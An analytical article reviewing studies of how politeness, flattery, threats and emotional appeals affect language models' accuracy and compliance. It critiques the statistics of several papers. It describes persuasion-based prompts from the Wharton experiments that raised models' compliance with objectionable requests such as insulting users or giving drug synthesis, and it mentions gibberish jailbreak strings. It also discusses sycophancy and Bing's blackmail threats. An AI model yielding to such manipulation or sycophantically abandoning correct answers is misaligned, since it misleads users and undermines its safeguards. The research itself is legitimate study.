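# How Human Social-Influence Cues Change Language Model Behavior

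## What social-influence cues are and why a language model might respond to them

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and people who type to one tend to write as they would to a person. Suppose that someone wants a summary of a long article. The request could take any of these forms:

- "Summarize this article in five sentences."
- "Could you please summarize this article in five sentences? Thank you."
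- "You explain things better than anyone. Summarize this article in five sentences."
- "Summarize this article in five sentences. I'll tip you $200 for a good one."
- "Summarize this article in five sentences. Get it wrong and I'll have you shut down."

The article and the task are the same in all five versions. The second to fifth add courtesy, flattery, money or a threat, which might sway a human assistant. Such an addition is a social-influence cue, meaning wording that would sway a person through a relationship, an emotion, status or an incentive without changing the task. Experimenters add these cues, including the tips and threats that popular advice recommends, to a prompt (the text a user gives the model) and compare the model's replies with and without them.

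### The seven principles and the control prompt

Much of this research draws on the work of Robert Cialdini, a psychologist at Arizona State University who has spent his career studying how people get others to say yes. Influence at Work's *The Science of Persuasion*, on Cialdini's website, lists seven principles and describes them as shortcuts people use when they cannot weigh everything, such as trusting an expert. It also describes a restaurant study in which one mint with the bill raised tips by about 3% and two mints raised them by 14%. When the waiter left one mint, walked away, then turned back with an extra one "for you nice people", tips rose by 23%.

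In *Call Me A Jerk*, a group at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School that included Cialdini turned the seven principles into prompts (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025). They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, to call the user a jerk, which it often declines to do. For each prompt with a cue, they wrote a control prompt that differed only in lacking the cue.

| Principle | What moves people | Prompt with the cue | Control prompt |
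|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | They follow credible experts and officials | A world-famous AI developer said the model would help | A man with no knowledge of AI said so |
| Commitment | They act in line with what they have already said or done | The user asks for the insult "bozo" first, then "jerk" | The user asks only for "jerk" |
| Liking | They say yes more readily to those they like, and praise breeds liking | The user praises the model above other models | The user praises humans above other animals |
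| Reciprocity | They feel bound to return a favor | The user spent all their time on research for the model | The user spent a little time on it |
| Scarcity | They want more of what is running out | The model has 60 seconds in which to help | The model has infinite time |
| Social proof | They take their lead from comparable others | 92% of language models agreed to do this | 8% agreed |
| Unity | They favor those who share an identity with them | The user feels like family with the model | The user says that few people understand them |

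The controls in the right-hand column matter because a compliment also makes a prompt longer and chattier, and either of those could change the reply. Comparing the compliment with a bare request wouldn't show which of the three caused the change. Meincke and colleagues therefore matched their controls on length, tone and context. The liking pair is the best example, since both versions praise somebody and differ only in whom they praise. Other pairs are matched less closely, such as the commitment pair, where the prompt adds an extra exchange to the conversation.

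Some cues also carry information. The made-up claim that 92% of other models agreed is both peer pressure and information about what counts as normal. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), the group's follow-up, tests authority with a pair of scenarios in which either Marie Curie or an unknown woman asks a chemistry student about synthesis. A famous chemist plausibly has better reasons to ask. If a model helps more often when Curie asks, it could be deferring to her or guessing that her request is legitimate, and the pair cannot separate these explanations.

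One pair of replies can't show whether a cue had an effect, because a model's output varies from run to run even when the prompt stays the same. The 2025 experiment tested every combination of two requests, seven principles and two prompt types, and ran each of the 28 combinations 1,000 times. The 2026 experiment tested every combination of three models, six regulated substances, seven principles and two prompt types, with 500 conversations for each, or 126,000 in total. The effect of a cue is the difference between the rate with the cue and the rate with its control.

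### Accuracy and compliance

Studies in this field measure two outcomes, accuracy and compliance, which popular accounts often conflate. Accuracy is the share of test questions that a model answers correctly, scored against an answer key. Compliance means that the model does what the user asked. Researchers measure it on requests that the model often refuses, and someone has to judge whether each reply did what was asked.

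The Wharton experiments don't support the claim that flattery gets better answers from chatbots, even if it makes them break their rules. In 2025 Meincke and colleagues stated that they had not examined whether encouragement improves a model's work, and they left the question to later research. Their scoring could not have answered it. For the 2026 study, a language model sorted replies into three levels: refusal, a partial reply that named chemicals but withheld quantities or temperatures, and a full reply with specifics. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (a correlation of about 0.73). The scale measures how much information a reply gives, so a reply full of confident, wrong quantities could still get the highest rating.

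Cues can lower accuracy as well as raise it. A model that drops a correct answer because the user seems to want a different one shows sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or please the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. A user who wanted agreement may see this as good service, which is another reason to treat accuracy and user satisfaction as separate outcomes.

An experiment can also miss a cue's effect if the model already complies almost every time. In the 2025 experiment, the second request was for a way to make lidocaine, a local anesthetic. GPT-4o mini supplied one in 99.9% of conversations with the control prompt for liking, which left praise almost no room to raise compliance. For the 2026 experiment, the researchers first ran a pilot and chose substances for which models neither always refused nor always complied. This makes effects easier to detect, but the resulting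 percentages describe borderline requests and are not evidence about requests that a model refuses every time.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

The reason to expect any effect at all lies in how developers build these systems. They first train a model on an enormous body of human-written text with a single objective, which is to predict what comes next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as a conditional probability distribution:

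P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ)

Here w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), and the model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. To produce text, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the end, and runs the model again. Researchers call the text so far the context. It contains both the user's question and the user's compliment, and the model has no separate input for the question alone.

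To predict text well, a model has to learn more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. The base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, meaning the version that had gone through only this first stage of training, continued the story by having David write a lukewarm reference. Writing that continuation requires keeping track of what Linda knows and what David wants. Text about angry customers, pleading friends and bosses who threaten to fire someone requires the same kind of tracking. A model trained on human text can therefore lower its prediction error by learning how people respond to one another.

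A base model continues documents. One early way to make it act as an assistant is to give it a document that introduces a helpful assistant, shows some sample dialogue, and ends with the user's question and an open line for the assistant's reply. The most likely continuation is a helpful answer. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further to act as an assistant, often using human ratings of its replies. This training makes helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely.

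Refusals come largely from this second stage. Training makes a refusal probable in certain contexts, but its probability still depends on the rest of the context, so a model does not always refuse. In the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o mini complied with the two objectionable requests in about a third of conversations even when the prompt contained no persuasion.

An assistant model can also still behave like the text predictor it was built from. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a chat. Instead of writing a poem, the model continued with lines of file metadata, as though the sentence were in a programming notebook.

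### Four candidate explanations

Models may respond to these cues only because of prompt sensitivity, the tendency of a model's output to change with small changes in wording, social or not. The control prompts in the 2025 experiment show this sensitivity. All seven ended in the same request and lacked the cue under test, yet compliance with the insult request ranged from 2.1% under the unity control to 90.4% under the social proof control, and compliance with the lidocaine request ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. These gaps are wider than the average difference between cue and control. Meincke and colleagues also warn that minor variations of their prompts might not work as well.

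A single pair of prompts is therefore weak evidence. But sensitivity to wording alone gives no reason to expect social cues to push in one direction, and in 2026 the cue raised compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle. Those combinations are not independent trials, because they rest on only seven pairs of prompts. If each pair were independently as likely to lower compliance as to raise it, all seven would raise it once in 128 tries. The result is therefore unlikely to be luck, provided nobody picked the wordings because they had worked before. A better test would compare many phrasings of each cue with non-social edits of the same size.

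A second candidate explanation is a context effect, meaning a shift in output caused by text already in the conversation, whoever wrote it. A model shown a few examples of a pattern will usually continue it, which Shanahan and colleagues describe as carrying on "in the same vein". The same effect can undermine refusals. Marks and colleagues note that once a reply has begun compliantly, a compliant continuation becomes the likely one. This explanation applies most directly to commitment. A person who agrees to a small favor and then to a larger one is, on the usual account, trying to stay consistent with their own past conduct. When a model has just produced "bozo", its context contains an assistant insulting the user on request, and "jerk" continues that pattern. One could test this explanation by pasting in a "bozo" reply that the model never generated. If the effect is just as large, it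 does not depend on the model having made the commitment.

The Wharton group favors a third candidate, a learned human pattern, which is a regularity in human behavior that a model learns from text and reproduces. For each principle, Meincke and colleagues suggest a pattern the model might have learned. For example, titles and credentials come before words like "should" and "must", praise comes before a request that is then granted, and mentions of deadlines appear near "act now". Fine-tuning may add to this because human raters favor polite, cooperative replies. These explanations are plausible, but the group offers them as conjecture. They did not count how often such sequences occur in any training text, and they acknowledge in their 2025 summary that they do not know exactly why the effect occurs.

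They call the resulting behavior "parahuman", a term that GeekWire, a technology news site, credits them with coining. A parahuman model acts as if it were moved by human motives, for example as if it felt embarrassment or wanted to fit in. The term does not imply that the model actually feels or wants anything.

In one version of the learned-pattern explanation, Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot is best described as playing a character. The opening text introduces a helpful assistant, the model continues as such a character plausibly would, and each new line of conversation can develop or change that character. The model draws on the novels, screenplays and interviews in its training text. In early 2023, users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot elicited declarations of love and threats of blackmail from it. On this account, they had steered it into familiar scenes, such as one involving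 a rejected lover.

They add that the model keeps a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than settling on one in advance, and each new line narrows the range. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and has it reveal the answer. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier answers. This happens because the chatbot never chose an object, and its answers only narrowed the set of possible ones. On this account, a plea or a compliment shifts probability toward characters who would give way to it.

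Shanahan and colleagues wrote about base models and called the effect of fine-tuning on their account "unclear". This is a large gap, because almost every result in this field comes from fine-tuned assistants. Marks and colleagues try to close it by arguing that fine-tuning mostly refines one of the base model's existing characters, which they call the Assistant. They point to slips such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 explaining a craving for sugar with the words "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and to internal patterns from pretraining that stay in use after fine-tuning. Anthropic goes further in a companion piece, saying that human-like behavior "appears to be the default".

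The essay lists several facts that don't fit this view well. Researchers using automated search have found strings of near-gibberish that make models comply with harmful requests, whereas characters in novels don't give in to gibberish. Marks and colleagues class such cases as bugs in how the model portrays its character, which may be right but makes their account harder to refute. They also grant that current tools may be better at finding reused patterns than new ones, which would make the evidence for their view look stronger than it is. They are undecided on whether the character fully explains the model's behavior, and they describe views ranging from a model that hides alien goals of its own behind the character to a neutral engine that runs the character as an operating system runs a program.

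The last possible explanation is that a process inside the model affects its behavior much as an emotion or a motive affects a person's. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) reports patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to concepts such as "afraid" and "desperate". The model's behavior changed when the researchers used steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's internal activity. They call the result "functional emotions" and state that it does not show whether the model feels anything. Applied to social cues, the explanation would be that a threat in the prompt raises activity of the "afraid" kind, which alters the reply. Unlike the other explanations, this one requires a measurable internal state between cue and reply, and changing that state directly would have to change the reply even if the prompt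 stayed the same.

People who say that a model is "just imitating" humans could mean that it copies the drift of the current conversation, reproduces a regularity from its training text, or plays a character. They could even mean the internal process. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose understanding of a character's feelings shapes the performance, and found that the model's emotion patterns come from the first stage of training, while fine-tuning changes when they become active. On that evidence, an internal process is one way a model can imitate humans, so proving that either is present doesn't rule out the other.

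The four explanations can all be true of the bozo prompt at once. The first insult is in the context and makes a second more likely. In training text, people often grant a small request and then a larger one. An assistant that has just said "bozo" reads more like a playful character than a careful one. Some pattern of internal activity must also carry the difference between the two contexts forward to the next word, whether or not it resembles anything in a person. Only prompt sensitivity conflicts with the other explanations, and only when it is taken as the whole explanation, because that would mean the social meaning of the words has no effect.

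## How politeness, rudeness and flattery affect accuracy

Researchers measure how tone affects accuracy by putting a polite, rude or flattering sentence before exam questions and counting the correct answers. Several groups that did this between 2024 and 2026 reached opposite conclusions about politeness. Much of the disagreement comes from how many questions they used and what they counted as one observation. They all tested older or cheaper models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems of late 2026.

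### The first tests

Most later papers respond to *Should We Respect LLMs?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which tested prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. Native speakers ranked the prompts to check the levels. The English test used 5,700 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects. GPT-3.5 scored 60.0% with the politest prompt and 51.9% with the rudest. GPT-4's accuracy hardly tracked politeness. Its lowest score (73.9%) and highest (79.1%) came at neighboring levels in the middle of the scale, and it scored slightly higher with the rudest prompt (76.5%) than with the politest (75.8%).

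Llama 2 70B, a Meta model from 2023, scored 55.1% at the politest level, 51.3% at the second rudest and only 28.4% at the rudest, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Part of this drop may come from refusals rather than lost knowledge. In a separate task about stereotypes, the same model tended to refuse the rudest prompts, and a refusal on an exam question would normally count as a wrong answer. The base version of Llama 2, which had no fine-tuning to teach it to refuse, fell only to 51.2%. Fine-tuning also seems to have added some sensitivity beyond refusals, because even without the rudest level, the fine-tuned model's scores varied by about 6 points, compared with 2.5 for the base model.

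A year later, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton (2025) tested a much smaller change of tone in *Prompting Science Report 1*, comparing "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question". They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond 100 times per wording. GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often after "Please" on one question, and 63 points more often after "I order you" on another. With 100 attempts per wording, these differences are far too large to be chance.

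Across the whole set of questions, the differences between the two wordings cancelled out. Meincke and colleagues scored each question against three thresholds: right in every attempt, in 90% of attempts, and in most attempts. GPT-4o showed no significant difference between the wordings at any threshold. GPT-4o mini showed one only at the most lenient threshold, where "Please" scored 6.6 percentage points higher. Removing an instruction about how to format the answer, an edit with no social meaning, had a larger effect. It reduced the share of questions answered correctly in every attempt by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o mini.

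This looks like prompt sensitivity. If courtesy itself helped, most questions should shift in the same direction, and they don't. The swings probably occur because two answer options can be nearly tied on a hard question. The researchers set the model's randomness to zero, so it picked the most probable next token, and in a near tie any new wording can shift the probabilities enough to change which token that is.

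### Two questions out of fifty

*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025) reported that GPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions more accurately when the prompts were ruder. The researchers had ChatGPT's Deep Research feature write 50 questions in mathematics, history and science, along with the answer key. They phrased each question in five tones and ran the set ten times per tone. Average accuracy rose with each step in rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

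The insults were fairly mild. A typical one was "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?", whereas the rudest prompt in the 2024 study called the model a scumbag. Every prompt also had a fixed instruction with the words "Please answer this multiple-choice question", so even the very rude prompts included a polite request.

A four-point difference in accuracy on 50 questions is a difference of two questions. GPT-4o got 40 or 41 right in each run with very polite prompts, and between 41 and 43 with very rude ones. Dobariya and Kumar checked whether the gap could be luck using a paired t-test, which compares an average difference with how much that difference varies from one observation to the next. They treated each run as an observation, comparing ten accuracy scores for one tone with ten for another. The difference was significant for eight of the ten pairs of tones. For very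 rude against very polite prompts, the p-value (the chance of a gap at least this large if tone made no difference) was below 0.001.

That p-value concerns only whether the gap would show up again if GPT-4o retook the same 50-question test. Suppose a student sits one exam ten times with coffee and ten times without, and always scores two marks higher with it. The repeats make it very clear that the student does better on that exam with coffee, but we can't infer anything from them about a different exam, where the student might score two marks lower with it.

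Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and that rudeness raises its score from 40 to 42 out of 50 by correcting two wrong answers and changing nothing else. A thousand runs would all show the same gap, so a statistical test that counts each run as a data point would make the gap look certain. But only two answers changed, and two changes would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

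In February 2026, the Penn State researchers gave their 50 questions to four models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Its scores did not vary across ten runs. It scored 84% with neutral prompts and 92% with very rude ones, a gap of four questions. Dobariya and Kumar (2026) rate this sensitivity as strong in *Mind Your Tone*, a longer paper with the same main title as their earlier one. If only four answers changed, however, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

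They also ran GPT-4o again on the same questions, ten times per tone.

| Tone | GPT-4o, October 2025 paper | GPT-4o, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very polite | 80.8% | 82.2% |
| Polite | 81.4% | 81.8% |
| Neutral | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Rude | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| Very rude | 84.8% | 82.6% |

The advantage of very rude over very polite prompts shrank from 4 points to 0.4 points, or a fifth of a question. The difference between neutral and very polite prompts reversed. Neutral prompts did better in the first paper (p = 0.0024), and very polite prompts did better in the second (p = 0.023). OpenAI may have changed the model behind the name between the two papers, or some setting may have differed. Either way, a result that was significant across ten runs did not hold in the next ten runs on the same questions, which gives little reason to expect it to hold on new ones.

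### More questions, counted one by one

Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, borrowed the Penn State wordings in December 2025 and treated the question as the unit. They took 1,446 questions in six subjects from MMMLU, a benchmark covering the same 57 subjects as MMLU, and put each one to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout in three tones, ten times per tone. They first averaged the ten runs for each question. Then they took the difference between two tones on that question, and calculated a 95% confidence interval from how much the differences varied across questions:

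Δ ± t · s / √N

Δ is the average difference over N questions, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and t is a number close to 2. Extra runs make each question's score more precise, but the uncertainty about new questions goes away only as N grows. For the imaginary model above, with two changed answers out of 50, the formula gives an interval from about −2 to +10 points. A study with that result could not rule out slight harm from rudeness.

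Cai and colleagues made 54 comparisons across three models, six subjects and three pairs of tones. Four were significant, but about two or three would be expected by chance at the 5% level, and the study did not correct for the number of tests. All four were in philosophy and law. GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Scout each scored about 3 points lower in philosophy with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, and Llama also scored 2 points lower in law. GPT-4o mini scored 2 points lower in philosophy with very polite prompts than with neutral ones. Gemini had no significant differences.

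These data still lean slightly against rudeness. The very rude prompt scored lower in 27 of the 36 comparisons that involved it and higher in only five. The evidence is weaker than these counts suggest, because each very rude score appears in two comparisons and the example given for each tone is a single sentence. But the lean is the opposite of what the 50-question test found, and it comes from almost thirty times as many questions.

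Cai and colleagues suggest that tone matters more in the humanities, where questions need more interpretation. The Penn State paper of May 2026 does not support this. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the subjects most sensitive to tone included law, but also formal logic, high school physics and high school mathematics. Each subject had only ten questions, which Dobariya and Kumar list as a limitation, so a sensitivity of around 20% amounts to about two questions.

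### Flattery

In the same May 2026 paper, Dobariya and Kumar added flattering and threatening prompts to their five tones and tested them on 570 MMLU questions, ten from each subject. The flattering prompts told the model, for example, that it was the smartest one the user had known and "never wrong". Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 60.5% with the flattering prompts and 70.9% with no added sentence, a difference of 59 correct answers.

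This result is much better supported than the 50-question one. Flash Lite again gave practically identical answers in every run, so the researchers had to test by question instead of by run. They used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where one tone led to a right answer and the other to a wrong one. The drop was still highly significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Flattery had smaller effects on the other three models, which the researchers again tested by run. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5 nano and half a point for GPT-4o, and rose by 0.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

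Dobariya and Kumar's explanation amounts to sycophancy, which fits this experiment badly because the user never hints at an answer for the model to agree with. The difference could instead come from length, since the flattering prompts put about thirty more words before the question than the neutral prompt does. A control like the one in the Wharton group's insult experiment, with equally long praise of somebody else, would help separate the effect of flattery from that of length.

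In July 2026 the same researchers published a version with better-matched lengths, *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026). They gave all seven tones, including neutral, a sentence or two of 18 to 25 words, and again ran 570 questions ten times on the same four models. This time they told the models to reason step by step before answering. Flash Lite's loss from flattery shrank to 1.4 points, or eight questions. This may be due to the matched lengths or to the reasoning, which by itself seems to have raised the model's scores a great deal (from 71% to 88% with the neutral prompt). Because both changed at once, comparing the two papers doesn't show which was responsible.

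Together, the papers compare flattery with a neutral prompt eight times, twice for each model. Flattery scored lower in six of these comparisons and was never the best of the seven tones. These results don't support praising a model to get more correct answers.

The other tones did not keep their places from one paper to the next:

| Model | Best tone, May 2026 | Worst tone, May 2026 | Best tone, July 2026 | Worst tone, July 2026 |
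|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Neutral (81.3%) | Threatening (79.3%) | Rude (89.0%) | Neutral (87.8%) |
| GPT-5 nano | Neutral (82.4%) | Threatening (71.2%) | Very rude (87.0%) | Polite (86.2%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Threatening (90.7%) | Neutral (89.4%) | Neutral (90.1%) | Rude (87.7%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Polite (73.0%) | Flattering (60.5%) | Neutral (88.3%) | Rude (85.3%) |

Between the two papers, the neutral prompt went from best to worst for GPT-4o and from worst to best for Gemini 2.5 Flash. No model had the same best or worst tone in both papers. The researchers had rewritten their sentences between the papers, so "rude" refers to different wording in each half of the table. The effects seem to depend on the particular sentence and model, and they have no consistent direction that a user could rely on.

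The table also weakens the idea, from both *Mind Your Tone* papers, that more advanced models ignore tone. The second paper's evidence was that GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 97% in every tone on the 50 questions, but those questions were too easy for them. On the paper's 570 questions, GPT-5 nano's scores across tones spread over 11 points.

### Tone and the length of answers

The July paper is mainly about cost. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, and Kumar and Dobariya counted the tokens in each reply. Reply length varied far more than accuracy. Flash Lite used an average of 2,195 tokens per question with the polite prompt and 1,222 with the neutral one, or 44% fewer. GPT-4o used 291 with the flattering prompt and 223 with the rude one, and was slightly more accurate with the rude one.

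It would be a mistake to attribute this result to tone, because the sentences also give different instructions about the task. The rude sentence tells the model not to "give any extra text", the very rude one asks for an answer without commentary, the neutral one asks for a single letter, and the polite one tells the model to evaluate the question "carefully". A model that follows these instructions will write less or more regardless of tone, so the sentences are not pure social-influence cues by the definition used here.

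The errors fit the idea that the rude prompt lowers accuracy because it also demands an immediate answer. Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Flash Lite got right with the neutral prompt and wrong with the rude one. The overall gap is 17 questions, so about eight must have gone the other way. In about 20 of the 25, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after a shortcut in its reasoning. One physics question involved a launch from a moving truck. After the rude prompt, the model applied the standard 45-degree rule, treated the truck's speed as irrelevant and finished in 435 tokens. After the neutral prompt, it worked through the full derivation in 10,358 tokens and got the answer right. An order to hurry might lead a person to make the same mistake, even if the rudeness didn't bother them.

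### What norms of politeness predict

If models pick up human manners from text, polite prompts should work better than rude ones, because people are more willing to help when someone asks politely. The best level of politeness should also differ between languages, because languages differ in how they express respect.

Yin and colleagues tested prompts in Japanese and Chinese. Japanese has an elaborate grammar of honorifics, so a lack of respect should stand out more than in English. On 5,591 Japanese questions, GPT-3.5 was least accurate at the rudest level (44.8%) but most accurate at the second rudest (52.0%). GPT-4 stayed between 71.2% and 73.6% at every level. In Chinese, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell at both ends of the politeness scale, while GPT-4's changed by less than one percentage point.

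The best level of politeness differs by language, as Yin and colleagues had predicted, but it also differs by model within a language. Their explanations for the details mostly concern exam wording rather than respect. They suggest that very polite prompts hurt accuracy in Chinese because Chinese exam questions contain no polite phrases, and that the levels where a Japanese model did best are the ones most common in Japanese exams. If so, a model does best with wording that resembles the exams in its training text. The most insulting prompt gave GPT-3.5 its lowest score in all three languages, but gave GPT-4 its lowest score only in Japanese.

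A newer study, *No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and colleagues, 2026), covered a wider range of languages but did not measure accuracy. Its collection, PLUM, has 1,500 prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish, such as requests to explain quantum entanglement. Five models, including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3, answered each prompt with no earlier conversation, after a polite one and after a rude one, producing 22,500 replies. Software scored each reply on eight qualities, including coherence, grammar and readability, and averaged the scores, so a fluent explanation with incorrect physics could score well.

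Mehta and colleagues predicted from politeness theory that friendly prompts would score highest, followed by deferential prompts, plain commands, and two kinds of rude prompts. The results contradicted this ranking, with tone making no significant difference in English or Hindi. Tone did make a significant difference in Spanish, but blunt challenges (in the English version, "Seriously? You don't already know how quantum entanglement works?") scored 0.068 higher than friendly requests, on a scale where most averages were around 0.5 to 0.6.

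Their abstract nevertheless reports improvements of up to 11% from politeness. That figure matches the effect of the earlier conversation on one model, Llama 3 in English, not the effect of a polite prompt. Across the five models, English replies scored 0.03 higher after a polite history than after a rude one, a significant difference. This could be a context effect, but it could also come partly from the scoring, because one of the eight qualities scored is how closely a reply resembles the previous prompts. An ordinary explanation of physics doesn't resemble insulting prompts, and resemblance was one of the two scores that a rude history lowered most.

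Mehta and colleagues attribute the Spanish result to a preference for direct, expressive speech in Spanish, and the higher, though not significantly higher, scores for deference in Hindi to a tradition of indirectness. These explanations may be right, but they proposed them after seeing the scores. A fair test would have native speakers predict which wording would produce the most correct answers in each language, then check those predictions on questions that none of the models had seen.

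## Whether emotional appeals improve answers

An emotional appeal tells the model how the user feels about a task, or how much depends on it. The best-known claim that such appeals improve answers comes from *Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their method, EmotionPrompt, adds one of eleven short texts to the end of an ordinary prompt. They reported a relative gain of 115% on one set of tasks, but the average gain from the same texts was much smaller on most of their tests.

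| No. | Text added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| 1 | A request for a confidence score between 0 and 1 |
| 2 | "This is very important to my career." |
| 3 | "You'd better be sure." |
| 4 | "Are you sure?" |
| 5 | "Are you sure that's your final answer?" and a suggestion to take another look |
| 6 | A request for a confidence score and the main reasons, and a remark that the task is vital to the user's career |
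| 7 | The question from no. 5, then "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence" and a promise of results |
| 8 | "Embrace challenges as opportunities for growth", and a sentence about success |
| 9 | "Stay focused and dedicated to your goals", and a sentence about achievement |
| 10 | "Take pride in your work and give it your best", and a sentence of praise |
| 11 | "Remember that progress is made one step at a time", and a sentence about determination |

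Li and colleagues based these on psychological theories of how people monitor themselves, build confidence and regulate their emotions. Not all are social-influence cues as defined here. Number 1 has no emotional content, and number 6 asks for reasons, which changes the task. Number 6 was also the most effective of the eleven on the harder set of tasks.

The researchers tested six models from 2022 and 2023: Flan-T5-Large, Vicuna, Llama 2, BLOOM, ChatGPT and GPT-4. They used 24 small tasks from a set called Instruction Induction, such as giving a word's plural or naming the larger of two animals, and 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection. The BIG-Bench tasks were scored so that 0 means random guessing and 100 means the level of human experts.

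### Where the 115% came from

These are some of the scores that Li and colleagues reported, averaged over the six models:

| Test | Plain prompt | Average of the 11 texts | Best of the 11 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction Induction, no worked examples | 51.65 | 51.98 | 55.24 |
| Instruction Induction, five worked examples | 47.97 | 50.02 | 52.40 |
| BIG-Bench, human-written prompts | 10.16 | 10.61 | 11.92 |
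| BIG-Bench, machine-written prompts | 2.39 | 5.20 | 7.47 |

The 115% matches the average of the relative gains in the two BIG-Bench rows. With human-written prompts, the best text raised the score from 10.16 to 11.92, a gain of 17.3%. With prompts written by a program called APE, it raised the score from 2.39 to 7.47, a gain of 212.6%. Averaging the relative gains in the four Instruction Induction settings also gives the 8.00% that the abstract reports for those tasks.

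The headline figure uses the best text for each model and averages percentage gains over very small starting scores, where even a slight improvement produces a huge percentage. With the best text, Llama 2's BIG-Bench score rose from 0.06 to 2.05, more than thirty times the original but still barely better than guessing.

The average text helped much less on Instruction Induction without examples. It raised scores by a third of a point overall but lowered them for three of the six models, including GPT-4, which fell from 80.75 to 78.96.

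The average emotional text made a large difference only with the machine-written prompts, and selecting the best text can't explain a gain in the average. Three quarters of that gain came from ChatGPT and GPT-4. But the machine-written prompts were poor to begin with. GPT-4 scored 22.69 with the human-written prompts and 6.70 with the machine-written ones, and the average emotional text raised the lower score to 14.67. "Let's think step by step" raised it only to 8.77, so not every addition would have helped as much. Without a control prompt, such as a calm sentence of the same length about the same task, it is hard to know whether the emotion helped or the extra text made a bad instruction clearer.

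### The best of eleven

Reporting the best of several attempts produces a gain even when none of them does anything. Suppose that all eleven texts are useless, and that each measured score differs from the model's true score by a random error. Assume that the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of two points. For one text to come out on top with an error of x (in units of σ), the other ten must all have errors below x. The expected error of the winner is therefore

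E[max] = σ ∫ x · 11 · φ(x) · Φ(x)¹⁰ dx ≈ 1.586 σ

where φ is the normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of an error below x. With σ = 2, the best useless text appears to gain about 3.2 points on average. The chance that all eleven score below the true value, so that nothing looks helpful, is 1 in 2,048.

Averaging over six models doesn't remove this bias, because Li and colleagues picked the best text separately for each model. On Instruction Induction without examples, the best text beat the average one by 3.26 points, close to the calculated 3.2. That match means little, because the calculation assumes a standard error of two points. A score on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 points if the model gets half of them right, so an average over 24 such tasks has a standard error of about 1 point. That would reduce the lead expected by chance to 1.6 points. The errors would also be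 correlated if some questions are hard whatever text is added, and a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 3.2 to about 2.2.

I think luck explains part of the gap and real differences between the texts explain the rest, but those differences need not be emotional. Models are sensitive to wording, which alone could make a text suit one model and one set of tasks. "This is very important to my career" did best on Instruction Induction but poorly on BIG-Bench. A fair test would choose the best text using half of the questions and report its score on the other half.

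On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that often lead models to repeat common falsehoods, Li and colleagues reported average improvements of 19% in truthfulness and 12% in informativeness. These figures match the results of the best text for each model, chosen separately for each measure. With one text, all of Vicuna's answers were truthful but none were informative, which can happen when a model declines to commit to any answer. ChatGPT's answers were most informative when the text asked for a confidence score, but that request reduced truthfulness from 75% to 61%. Averaged over all eleven texts and three models, truthfulness rose by about 3 points and informativeness fell by about 5.

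Li and colleagues also had 106 people, mostly students in their early twenties, rate GPT-4's answers to 30 questions with and without an emotional text in the prompt. Ratings of quality, truthfulness and social responsibility were 10.9% higher on average with the emotional text. This is evidence that the raters preferred those particular answers. But the study used only one answer per question and prompt, so chance variation in GPT-4's answers is counted as an effect of the prompt, and having many raters doesn't correct for it.

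### The replication

In *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) recalculated the gains using the average text instead of the best one. They got relative gains of 4.42% on BIG-Bench, which is less than half a point on the 100-point scale, and 2.58% over all the benchmarks. Their figures fit the rows for human-written prompts, so they leave out the machine-written prompts, where the original study had its largest average gain.

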